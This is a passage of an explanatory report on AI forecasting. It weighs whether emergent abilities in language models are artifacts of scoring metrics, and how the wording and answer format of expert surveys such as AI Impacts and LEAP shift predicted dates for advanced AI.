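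One detail of this study weakens the earlier evidence from LaMDA. The Brier score improved before the turning point, but it got no better than 0.75. A model can get 0.75 on four-option questions by giving every option a 25% chance without reading the question. So a smoothly improving Brier score may only mean a model is becoming less confident in its wrong guesses.

Still, Du and colleagues found that only the start of improvement was sudden. Once the loss fell below 2.2, scores climbed gradually. The 2.2 threshold applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens. They also warn that further training may not bring any new turning points.

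Sudden changes also happen while a single model is training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of 34 models by Olsson and colleagues. Every model with more than one layer abruptly became better at learning from earlier parts of its input after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The study used a continuous measure, so a pass mark can't explain the change.

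Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suggest that some jumps are partly luck. They trained small models to count or add, using hundreds of random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order of its training data. Everything else stayed the same. As the models got larger, performance jumped suddenly with some seeds and improved at a nearly steady rate with others.

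The jumps appeared because the training runs fell into two clusters. For addition, the researchers trained models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, some runs learned a method that worked on the longer numbers and others didn't, with few in between. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size, but someone who trained only one model at each size would see a jump whenever a successful run followed an unsuccessful one.

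Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact match had created the clusters by replacing it with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer. The clusters were still there. They also found one abrupt change at three layers, where some runs learned the general method, which no model with fewer layers had done.

Repeating this with large models would have cost too much. Instead, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, a public language model with 500 million parameters, reset its last layers in 80 random ways and trained it further on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, one cluster of models scored close to 0% and the other scored 25% or more, with 25% being the score expected from guessing. The models near zero weren't giving valid multiple-choice answers. The clusters therefore differed mainly in whether a model had learned the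 format of the test, which is a much smaller achievement than learning the subjects.

If large models behave in the same way, a yes-or-no question has an advantage over an average score. A forecaster who expects an average of 50% might mean that every training run will get half the answers right, or that half the runs will succeed completely. A developer who can afford only one run would want to know which, and could naturally ask, "Will this run learn the method?"

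So some jumps come from the metric and others don't. These studies don't show how common each kind is among the abilities that matter most today, because they used small or old models and mostly simple tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### Could anyone have predicted the jumps?

Schaeffer and colleagues found their smooth curves by rescoring existing answers. This doesn't show that anyone could have used those curves to predict a larger model's exact-match scores, an objection Wei raised in his blog post. He agreed that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if people could use it to predict the metric they care about, but he had not yet seen substantial evidence that they could. He wrote that some behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the computation.

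The p^L formula suggests why this is hard. Suppose a forecaster is fairly sure that the next model will get between 92% and 98% of tokens right. Her forecast for accuracy then ranges from 43% to 82% on ten-token answers and from 2% to 36% on fifty-token answers.

A forecaster also has to know how the errors are distributed across answers. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't independent. If a model gets 90% of tokens right in ten-token answers, its exact-match score could be 90% if all the errors fall in a tenth of the answers, or zero if every answer contains one error. Even a perfect forecast of average token accuracy would therefore be consistent with exact-match scores from zero to 90%.

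Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to forecast the strict score directly in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt the same problem repeatedly until it succeeds a set number of times. If it needs K attempts to succeed r times, its estimated success rate is r/K. With up to 100,000 attempts per problem, this can detect success rates as low as about one in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

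They trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. For this they fitted a curve of the same form as Schaeffer and colleagues' model:

success rate ≈ exp(−cN^(−α)), with α now positive

They predicted a success rate of 5.987% on HumanEval, a test of writing computer code, and the model achieved 5.990%. This relative error of 0.05% is the figure in the paper's abstract, but their other three predictions by the same method were off by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%. The target model was only 1.6 times as large as the largest model they had fitted. Still, these were real forecasts of strict scores, including one on a task that other researchers had cited as emergent.

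Other tasks didn't follow the curve. Hu and colleagues examined eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, performance accelerated faster than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, which left too few data points to judge.

Hu and colleagues proved that a popular explanation of emergence, that difficult tasks have many steps, can't account for the acceleration if each step follows their formula. Progress on the easy steps helps at first, but the hardest step eventually limits performance, so growth slows. They suggest instead that a model may contain several internal mechanisms, any one of which can solve the task. The mechanism that improves fastest with size eventually contributes the most, even if it contributed almost nothing in small models. A forecaster who fits a curve to the small models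 would then be studying the wrong mechanism. This explanation fits the data better, but Hu and colleagues call their own test of it superficial.

PassUntil doesn't work for multiple-choice tests because guessing succeeds too often. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied why scores on these tests are hard to predict. They used five model families and twelve benchmarks, and traced how a model's raw probabilities on each question become its final score.

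The first quantity measured was the log of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a science test, this tracked training computation closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. When the correct answer was compared with only the other listed options, that share fell to 40%. Converting the result into a Brier score made little difference, but scoring it as right or wrong reduced the correlations again.

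Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend partly on how a model spreads probability across the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives 40% to the correct answer out of four. It gets the question right if it gives 20% to each of the others, but wrong if it gives 60% to one of them. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore has to predict how the probability of each wrong answer will change with scale. These changes vary a great deal and don't cancel out over many questions.

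In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered the Brier score as a metric that makes emergence disappear. In 2024, all three worked on this study and found that the score doesn't restore predictability. A metric can therefore be continuous and produce a smooth-looking curve without being much use for forecasting.

The record on prediction is mixed. According to Hu and colleagues, OpenAI reported that it had predicted some of GPT-4's task performance using less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. OpenAI didn't disclose the method and acknowledged that it still couldn't predict some abilities.

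### When people care about the strict score

Wei's other main reply is that exact match is often what people want. If someone asks a model for 15 + 23, the answer should be 38. A metric could give partial credit for 37, but the amount would be arbitrary. Edit distance isn't a natural choice either, because if each digit is a token, it treats 48 and 39 as equally close to 38, even though 48 is off by 10 and 39 by only 1.

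The same is true of many uses of AI. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account. Suppose a job becomes worth automating when a model completes it without errors 80% of the time. Under the p^L model, a ten-token job needs 97.8% accuracy per token, and a hundred-token job needs 99.8%. A developer might correctly report that the error rate fell slowly for years, while a customer correctly reports that the product went quite suddenly from useless to useful.

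But strict scores aren't always the most useful. A programmer may be glad of a draft with one bug if she can find and fix it in a minute. In that case, the number of errors is a better guide to the model's value than the share of perfect drafts. The right metric depends on whether somebody will check the work and how much effort checking takes. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they know of no research on whether people's judgements of AI have a threshold.

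Replacing a strict milestone with a smooth metric can change the question being forecast. "When will a model solve 80% of these problems?" and "How many errors will models make on these problems?" are both reasonable questions. A forecaster can use the second to help answer the first, but only if she has some idea of how errors cause a model to fail a problem.

### A curve over scale is not a curve over time

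The plots in this debate have model size, training computation or loss on the horizontal axis, not time. To predict the date of a milestone from them, a forecaster has to estimate how quickly developers will build larger models and how much the scale needed to reach the milestone will fall in the meantime.

An ability that improves gradually as models get larger can still appear suddenly. Suppose an ability goes from 10% to 90% over a 22-fold increase in model size. If the largest models triple in size each year, the rise takes almost three years, but if one company releases a model 26 times as large as its last, the public may see the whole rise in a day. Conversely, an ability that jumps sharply at a critical size would seem to develop slowly if several companies approached that size cautiously and released many models on the way.

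The scale a model needs for a given ability also changes. Wei and colleagues found 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, scored close to chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion did better. They suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this. Researchers first found that training on written instructions helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but others soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. Du and colleagues note that LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, beat the largest GPT-3 on MMLU.

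Better methods can bring a forecast date much closer. Suppose an ability seems to need 100 times more training computation than today's largest model used, and the largest models use four times more computation each year. At that rate, the wait is about 3.3 years. If better methods also cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, the wait falls to less than two years.

Some advances don't come from scale. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the scores of existing large models once researchers tried it. Nobody could have predicted that improvement, or the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, by plotting earlier scores against model size, however smooth the metric.

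### Would general AI be foreseeable?

*AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, concluded from the work of Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that readers needn't worry about stumbling onto AGI by accident. It put this under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable" and quoted Schaeffer as saying, "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The article doesn't define AGI. It appeared weeks after more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a pause in large AI experiments, partly because they thought the models were unpredictable.

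The experiments showed that several apparent jumps in arithmetic and other test tasks look smooth under another metric, but they don't show that people could foresee AGI. To do that, people would need to choose a suitable metric in advance, know what value of it corresponds to AGI, and predict when models will reach that value. Arithmetic is an easy case because every problem has a known answer and researchers can count the wrong digits, whereas nobody has an equivalent measure for general intelligence.

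A better argument for the article's view is that AGI is a broad collection of abilities, and broad averages tend to be steadier than single tests. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues cite Gadre and colleagues, who found clearer trends when they combined dozens of benchmarks than in individual tasks. Even if many skills each appear suddenly, they may do so at different scales, so that the total rises smoothly.

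The trend in average performance is a good guide to when AGI will arrive if a system counts as AGI once it does well on average. But if it has to do everything that people can do, the date depends on the last missing ability, which might arrive without much warning. A definition under which a system must meet every criterion on a long list therefore makes the date of AGI both later and harder to predict.

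"See it coming" could also mean, more weakly, that people will notice AI getting steadily more capable before it reaches AGI. That seems likely, and the smooth curves give it some support. But noticing a trend is much easier than predicting the year it will cross a threshold. Evidence for the stronger meaning would require forecasts that researchers made before training a model and then checked against the results. Hu and colleagues did this, but their model was only 1.6 times as large as those they had already studied, and they overestimated one success rate by 19%.

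## How far do expert dates move when the question is reworded?

Many published dates for general AI come from surveying researchers rather than extrapolating trends. AI Impacts has surveyed researchers four times. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey, from 2024, and summarizes the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

When the same question gets an earlier date than it did a year before, researchers have presumably changed their minds about AI. The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys can also show the effect of wording, because they randomly assigned respondents to different versions of a question. Some respondents estimated when every task would be automated, and others estimated when every occupation would be. Separately, some had to name a year and others a probability.

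### Who answered which question

AI Impacts invited researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, to take its surveys, and got 352 replies in 2016 and 738 in 2022. In 2023 it invited authors from six venues, paid respondents $50 each and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Respondents from the four added venues had similar opinions to the rest, so the wider invitation probably didn't cause the change in forecast dates after 2022.

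No respondent answered every question in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). 1,714 people estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, and 774 estimated when full automation of labor (FAOL) would. Grace and colleagues fitted gamma curves to the answers and averaged the curves within each group.

About one in thirteen respondents in 2023 (206 people) gave at least one impossible answer, saying that a milestone was less likely to have happened by a later year than by an earlier one. Grace and colleagues discarded those answers. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so many were probably forming a view as they answered, which would make them more sensitive to wording.

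### Every task or every occupation

Respondents to the HLMI question had to forecast when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their instructions were to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people adopt.

In the FAOL questions, an occupation becomes "fully automatable" once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people. The same two instructions applied. FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", which means that in every line of work, machines "could be built to carry out the task" with better results and at a lower cost than people.

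These are the years in which the combined forecasts reached 50%:

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The dates in the table come from the 2025 journal version of Grace and colleagues' paper, and other papers give different ones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a similar survey from 2019, gives the HLMI date from the 2016 survey as 2058. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the original paper on the 2016 survey, lists a median answer of 100 years for FAOL, which would be 2116. The table's date of 2136 comes from the averaged curve instead.

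The order of the dates is even stranger than the size of the gap, because HLMI shouldn't arrive before FAOL. An occupation such as surgery is also a complicated task, and the FAOL question itself calls an occupation "the task". Machines that can do every task can therefore do every job. The reverse order is possible, because machines might master every paid job and still fail at something nobody pays for. FAOL also requires only that machines "could be built" to do the work, while HLMI requires that they "can" do it, which if anything makes FAOL the easier milestone.

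Averaging the curves can't explain the whole gap. In the 2016 survey, the median answer for FAOL is 2116, still 55 years after that survey's combined date for HLMI.

But the 69-year gap between the medians overstates how much the two groups disagreed. HLMI reached a 10% chance in 2027 and FAOL in 2037, only ten years later. Linear interpolation between the 10% and 50% dates puts HLMI at about 30% by 2037, so the groups differed by roughly 20 percentage points for that year. The medians are much further apart because the FAOL curve takes another 79 years to rise from 10% to 50%, and on a curve that flat, a modest difference in probability moves the median by decades.

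The far end of the FAOL curve also rests on little evidence. Half of the FAOL group gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so their probabilities for years after 2073 come from fitted curves. These are gamma curves, which always approach 100%, so they can't properly represent someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that FAOL never happens.

This may be why the FAOL date is so unstable. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in little more than a year. Over the same two periods, the HLMI date moved one year earlier and then another 13 years earlier.

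### Why would jobs take longer than tasks?

Respondents may have taken "task" to mean something short and well specified, such as drafting a contract. A lawyer's job also includes finding out what the client wants, deciding whether a contract would help and dealing with whatever goes wrong afterwards. Someone who read the word that way could reasonably expect machines to do every task long before they could do every job. On that reading, HLMI is the easier milestone, and the order of the dates makes sense.

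Another possibility is that people thought of tasks as mental work but included physical work when thinking about occupations. Grace and colleagues suggested this in their 2024 preprint, partly based on their experience of testing the questions, but left it out of the journal version. It can't be the whole explanation, because in 2023 respondents predicted a later date for automating AI researchers than for HLMI, even though AI research is mostly desk work. The survey's list of individual tasks also included physical work, such as wiring a house and folding laundry.

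The preprint also suggested that some people took "automation" to include adoption, despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues made the same mistake, so it is easy to make. The FAOL group had read the instruction several questions earlier, when the survey defined an automatable occupation, and some may have forgotten it. But if adoption explained the whole gap, respondents would be expecting employers to keep hiring people for about 70 years after machines could do every job better and more cheaply. That is much longer than the two to four decades that American factories took to benefit from electricity. Adoption is also a poor explanation for the late date respondents gave for automating the job of AI researcher, since AI laboratories would probably be among the first employers to use such machines.

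Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". People dating FAOL could allow for a war or a pandemic that stops AI research. A rough calculation suggests that this difference explains little of the gap between the forecasts. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, it should be about 30% likely by 2037 without disruption, but the FAOL group gave 10%. To account for that, disruption would have to prevent two thirds of the cases in which machines would otherwise have succeeded by then. Few researchers can have thought disruption that likely within 14 years, and most of those who didn't see the clause probably never considered it.

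The FAOL group also answered more questions before the FAOL question. They estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable and estimated a date for that too. This was good preparation, because FAOL isn't reached until the last occupation can be automated. HLMI similarly depends on the last task, but the HLMI question didn't ask people to name the hardest task. Some of them may have pictured a typical task and given a date that was too early by their own standards. This explanation also doesn't easily explain the AI researcher forecasts, because respondents made them before they had to think about the last occupation.

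Questions about individual tasks probably matter less, because people in both groups answered them. Each respondent dated four of 39 tasks, and each task got around 250 answers. That implies about 2,400 respondents, more than the 1,714 in the HLMI group.

A narrow reading of "task" seems to fit best because it explains why a single desk job got a later date than "every task", which the other explanations don't easily account for. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Extending each person's rate of progress gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This supports the narrow reading, since an area such as computer vision is more like a collection of tasks than a job. The comparison is loose, however, because the calculation covers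 one area at a time and ignores any acceleration.

AI Impacts chose each person's four tasks at random and has published the anonymised answers. If people answered the task questions before the HLMI question, an analyst could check whether those who drew harder tasks gave later dates for HLMI. A link would suggest that examples shape what people take "every task" to mean.

The data can't fully separate the effect of reading "task" narrowly from that of reading "automation" as adoption, since both push FAOL later. They also can't isolate the effect of the preliminary questions, because everyone who dated FAOL had first answered questions about occupations. A new survey could vary one thing at a time, such as by adding the disruption clause to FAOL for half of the respondents, or by having half of the HLMI group name the hardest task before giving a date. It could also put both questions to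 the same people and ask them to explain any gap. AI Impacts already tests its questions on people who explain their reasoning aloud, and a few dozen such interviews about HLMI and FAOL might be more informative than another thousand forecast dates.

### Rewordings that change little

Some changes of wording have little effect. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research and gave half of the respondents an extra example of such research, about bias in AI. The extra example made no difference to the answers.

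The survey also included three versions of a question about whether AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The general version got a median of 5%, and adding "within the next 100 years" didn't change that. A version that specified human inability to control AI as the cause got a median of 10%, and its mean was 19.4%, against 16.2% for the general version. The estimates are again in the wrong order, since losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. Perhaps a named cause makes the disaster easier to imagine. The difference is small, though, and people tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can easily jump from 5% to 10%.

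Extinction questions and date questions aren't directly comparable, because a probability can't go above 100% and a date has no upper limit.

### Naming a year or giving a probability

The surveys also varied the form of the answer. In the *fixed-probabilities framing*, respondents said how many years it would take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the *fixed-years framing*, they gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the longest period was 40 years instead of 50, because AI Impacts repeated a mistake from an earlier survey for consistency.

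Someone with settled beliefs should answer both forms of the question consistently. If a forecaster names 2032 as the year by which a milestone is 50% likely, she should also answer "50%" when asked how likely it is by 2032.

The researchers' answers differed depending on how the question was framed. In 2023, those asked to name years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040. Those asked for probabilities by fixed years put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 falls between the two because Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's curves together. The fixed-years framing also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022, and accounts of those surveys put the difference for HLMI at between 10 and 20 years.

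The 17-year difference is only a quarter of the gap between HLMI and FAOL, but its cause is much easier to identify. AI Impacts randomly assigned equal numbers of respondents to two groups, and both read the same definition and instructions. The only differences were the form of the answer and how curve-fitting affected it.

Curve-fitting may account for some of the difference. Suppose a respondent puts the chance of HLMI at 5% within 10 years, 15% within 20 and 40% within 40. Her answers show only that her 50% date is more than 40 years away, so the specific year comes from the fitted gamma curve. Respondents who are asked to name years state their 50% date directly.

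People may also hesitate to give a high probability to something that still sounds like science fiction, which would make the fixed-years dates later. They may be reluctant to write down a very remote year, which would make the fixed-probabilities dates earlier. Grace and colleagues varied the questions because of work by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed in 1981 that people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. That work studied choices rather than date estimates, so it gives a reason to expect some effect of format but doesn't show which format will give the later date.

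The format effect is about as large as some real changes of opinion. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey of people who had also answered the 2016 survey. Their combined date for HLMI had moved back 14 years, from 2062 to 2076. The change between 2022 and 2023 was large enough to see despite the format effect. Even the format that produced the later date in 2023 gave a wait of 34 years, shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

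Nobody knows which format is more accurate. Researchers could test this by scoring the forecasts for individual tasks as their outcomes become known. Respondents dated these tasks in both formats and expected most of them to become feasible within ten years. But if AI progressed faster than nearly everyone expected, the format with earlier dates would score better on almost every task, even if it captured people's beliefs no more faithfully. A fair comparison would also need some milestones that arrived later than expected.

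### Is it reasonable to combine the answers?

Adamczewski combined the 2023 HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast, which reaches 50% in 2073. That is 26 years later than the HLMI date, the only one most write-ups mention, and 43 years earlier than the FAOL date.

The case for pooling is that each wording probably distorts people's answers differently. If both questions are about the same event and nobody knows which distorts more, using both is better than picking one. Grace and colleagues already average the two answer formats, which is easy to defend because respondents who give a probability and those who name a year have read the same definition.

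HLMI and FAOL are the same event only if respondents understood them that way. If one group had short, well-defined tasks in mind and the other had whole jobs in mind, both dates could be sensible answers to different questions, and the pooled date of 2073 would be a forecast of neither. The late date for AI researchers suggests that many people treated tasks and jobs differently. Pooling is therefore useful mainly as a warning to anyone who would otherwise quote 2047 alone. Someone who needs a date for a particular purpose, such as planning for unemployment, would do better to compare the two forecasts and see which wording is closer to the event that matters.

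The pooled date also depends on how much weight each question gets. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, so weighting every person equally would give an earlier date than weighting the two questions equally. Neither choice is obviously right, because AI Impacts decided how many people would see each question, and the split isn't evidence that either wording is better. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced the release of Adamczewski's analysis code, which readers can use to try other weights.

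## Can answer options and response formats change a forecast as much as definitions do?

The 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL came from two descriptions of nearly the same event. A forecast can also change when the milestone's definition stays the same, depending on what kind of number survey designers ask for, which answers they list and who will decide the outcome. A question the Forecasting Research Institute put to its LEAP panel in the summer of 2025 shows how.

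### Three scenarios for 2030

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. The descriptions take up more than two pages. Here are some of the details:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI reviews literature like a capable PhD student but rarely solves hard problems | AI-run laboratories with human assistants make quick but incremental advances | AI cuts years of research to months, weeks or days |
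| Freelance software jobs | AI does about half of those that take an experienced person 8 hours | AI does almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
| Novels | Drafts need heavy human rewriting | Drafts need only normal editing | AI writes novels of Pulitzer Prize quality |
| Household robots | They load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | They do it in any American home, as fast as most people | They do it anywhere in the world, and fix the plumbing too |

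The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. A capability counts only if the AI is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more than that professional's time.

Respondents had to forecast "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress", rather than how likely each scenario was. The institute plans to ask the panel, or another with a similar mix of experts, which scenario fits best in December 2030. The panel's votes will settle the question, a method called intersubjective resolution.

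The experts' average answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. Murphy and colleagues presented these numbers as chances in their report, released on 10 November 2025, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario. In a footnote, they described the question in yet another way, as asking for the probability that panellists would choose each scenario.

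Four days later, Yarrow Bouchard criticised the question on the Effective Altruism Forum in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025). Bouchard came to argue that a share of votes isn't a probability. If an election forecaster expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning might be 70%, 80% or 90%, but it isn't 55%. Another forum user, titotal, took the argument to the institute and persuaded it to correct the text.

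By 2 December, the report stated that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the rapid scenario fits best. The institute made the same change to its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quoted the corrected sentence in a December summary. But Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* presents the result as the odds experts gave to rapid progress.

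### What an answer of 23% implies

An example based on titotal's shows how far a vote share can be from a belief. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose it anyway. The average share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The number she should submit depends on how the institute scores her. If the penalty is the squared error, her best answer is this average, 36%. If the penalty is the absolute error, her best answer is the median outcome, which is 20% because she thinks a 20% share is 77% likely. Neither answer matches her belief, which is 23%. According to titotal, LEAP uses squared error.

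The calculation also works in reverse. If a is the share she expects to choose "rapid" when it happens, and b is the share when it doesn't, then an answer s implies a belief of

p = (s − b) / (a − b)

These are the beliefs that an answer of 23% implies under different assumptions about the panel:

| Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing it if it doesn't | Implied chance of rapid progress |
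|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 70% | 5% | 28% |

In the first row, where the panel is unanimous and right, the answer equals the forecaster's belief. Bouchard's example of such a case is a survey that asks what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. They will all know, so the share will be close to 0% or 100%, and Bouchard doesn't see how to turn such a forecast into a probability. If answers are scored by squared error, the forecast can be read as a probability, because a forecaster who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer 51%, even if they are sure that the share won't be anywhere near that. If answers are scored by absolute error, the same forecaster should answer 100%, as Bouchard expects.

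All this assumes that respondents worked out the best answer, and probably few did. The question and its scenarios fill three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what respondents have to predict. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said on the forum that he had misread the question. titotal suspects that many others gave their own probability of rapid progress. If so, the original text may have been closer to what respondents meant than the corrected one. The correction describes the question accurately, but the answers don't show how many people understood it.

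The same problem affects a later survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), in which Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists and others about the same three scenarios. They write that participants had to judge which scenario a panel of experts would choose, but they also present the results as the probability of each scenario. On average, economists gave 14% to the rapid-progress scenario.

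Asking people to predict a panel's judgment instead of the outcome itself could hide some of their disagreement. In the forecaster's case above, raising her belief by 10 percentage points raises her best answer by only 7. If everyone reasoned this way, their answers would be closer together than their beliefs. That could affect Karger and colleagues' conclusion that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about the effects of highly capable AI, rather than about how fast AI will progress. The conclusion may well be right, but it would be better supported if participants had given their own probabilities.

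### Why ask about a panel?

The institute wants to score its forecasters, so it needs an outcome that somebody can determine. Experts may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario happened, but the institute can count their votes. Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, replied to Bouchard that this approach builds on earlier wisdom-of-crowds research and lets the institute reward accuracy on a question that would otherwise have no agreed answer.

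Ezra Karger, another author, gave titotal a second reason. Suppose a panellist will describe AI progress as rapid no matter what happens. Asking him about his own view in 2030 would be useless, but he might still predict his colleagues' views well, and the institute can reward him for doing so.

titotal accepts that this is a reasonable point but doubts that one question can separate Bob's beliefs about AI from his beliefs about the panel. One person might say 50% because she thinks rapid progress is 50% likely and trusts the panel to recognise it. Another might say 50% because he thinks the panel will vote at random. titotal would ask people for their own probabilities first, without scoring them, and then ask one or two questions about the panel that the institute can score.

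LEAP already asks some questions that it can't score. In the same survey, respondents gave the probability that AI's effect on society by 2040 would reach each of six levels, from "technology of the month" to an event that alters the fate of the planet. The institute told them it would never resolve this question because the question is inherently subjective. To encourage careful answers, it offered ten $200 prizes for the best explanations. It could have done the same for the scenarios.

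A smaller change, asking the forecaster for the chance that more than half of the panel will choose "rapid", might also have worked. If 90% of the panel chooses "rapid" when that outcome happens and 20% when it doesn't, a majority chooses "rapid" exactly when it happens, so her answer would be 23%, the same as her belief. This works only if she trusts the majority to be right. In titotal's own version, she thinks the panel as a whole has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if it happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't, so her answer would be 36% again.

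### Is the slowest option too fast?

Bouchard originally objected to the answer options themselves. The slow scenario already includes AI that does half of all day-long freelance software jobs and writes songs as good as a major label's. She considers this close to AGI, if not AGI itself, and thinks that offering it as the slowest option could lead people to expect more progress. To show that the scenario is demanding, she notes that Metaculus users expect a reliable household robot in mid-2032, although their question has stricter criteria than the scenario.

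Murphy replied that "best matching" covers futures with less progress than the slow scenario or more than the rapid one. Someone who expects AI to stagnate can therefore predict votes for "slow". Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, made the same point on the forum but agreed that an option for progress slower than all three scenarios might have helped. Murphy said the team had tested versions with a section on current capabilities, but that longer surveys can also make answers worse.

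The reply shows that every future has an option, but the list could still affect the answers. It also means that the 28% for slow progress combines expectations of stagnation with expectations of steady improvement. Murphy and colleagues' own summary describes the scenario as a plateau "at close-to-current levels". According to Murphy, some respondents thought that AI had already reached it.

How demanding the scenario looks also depends on when one reads it. METR has since measured a 50% time horizon of 27 hours on its software tasks, which makes half of all eight-hour software jobs seem a modest target, though the robots may still be a harder one.

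Psychologists have studied how lists of options affect probabilities for decades. In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed *support theory*, according to which people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some support, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

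Splitting an outcome into named parts usually raises the total probability people give it, because it reminds them of possibilities they had overlooked. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people put the chance that a death was from natural causes at 58% on average, but the estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

Detailed descriptions can have a similar effect. The rapid scenario includes an AI agent that writes a prize-worthy novel, turns it into a film and negotiates the contracts. Each extra detail makes the scenario less likely to happen exactly as described, but may make rapid progress easier to imagine.

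The number of options also affects forecasts. In 2005, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described *partition dependence*, in which people tend to start by dividing probability equally among the options given and then adjust too little. Each option starts at about 33% when there are three and 25% when there are four.

For example, suppose a respondent privately gives 40% to less progress than the slow scenario, 30% to roughly the slow scenario, 20% to moderate progress and 10% to rapid progress. Suppose her stated forecast is a weighted average of these beliefs (70%) and an equal split across the options (30%). With LEAP's three options, she would give 17% to rapid progress and 59% to slow progress or less. Adding a fourth option for less progress than "slow" would change those figures to 14.5% and 64%.

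These weights are invented, but they suggest that one missing option would more likely shift the result by a few percentage points than reverse it. The effect could be larger if the slow scenario also changes what people consider normal progress. Researchers could measure both effects by randomly giving some respondents a fourth option.

The question about AI's effect on society may show the same pull towards equal shares. Experts gave a 16% chance that by 2040 AI would matter no more than a "technology of the year", such as the VCR. That seems high, since they also expected AI to assist 18% of American work hours by 2030. An equal split over the six levels would put 33% on the bottom two, so even a moderate pull towards an equal split could produce much of the 16%. But some experts may have thought AI was overhyped.

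### Five per cent or one in 15 million

A much larger effect appeared in a survey on human extinction that the institute published in 2023. According to Bouchard, when respondents gave the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. When the question asked for a "1 in X" chance and included the probabilities of other events, such as a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

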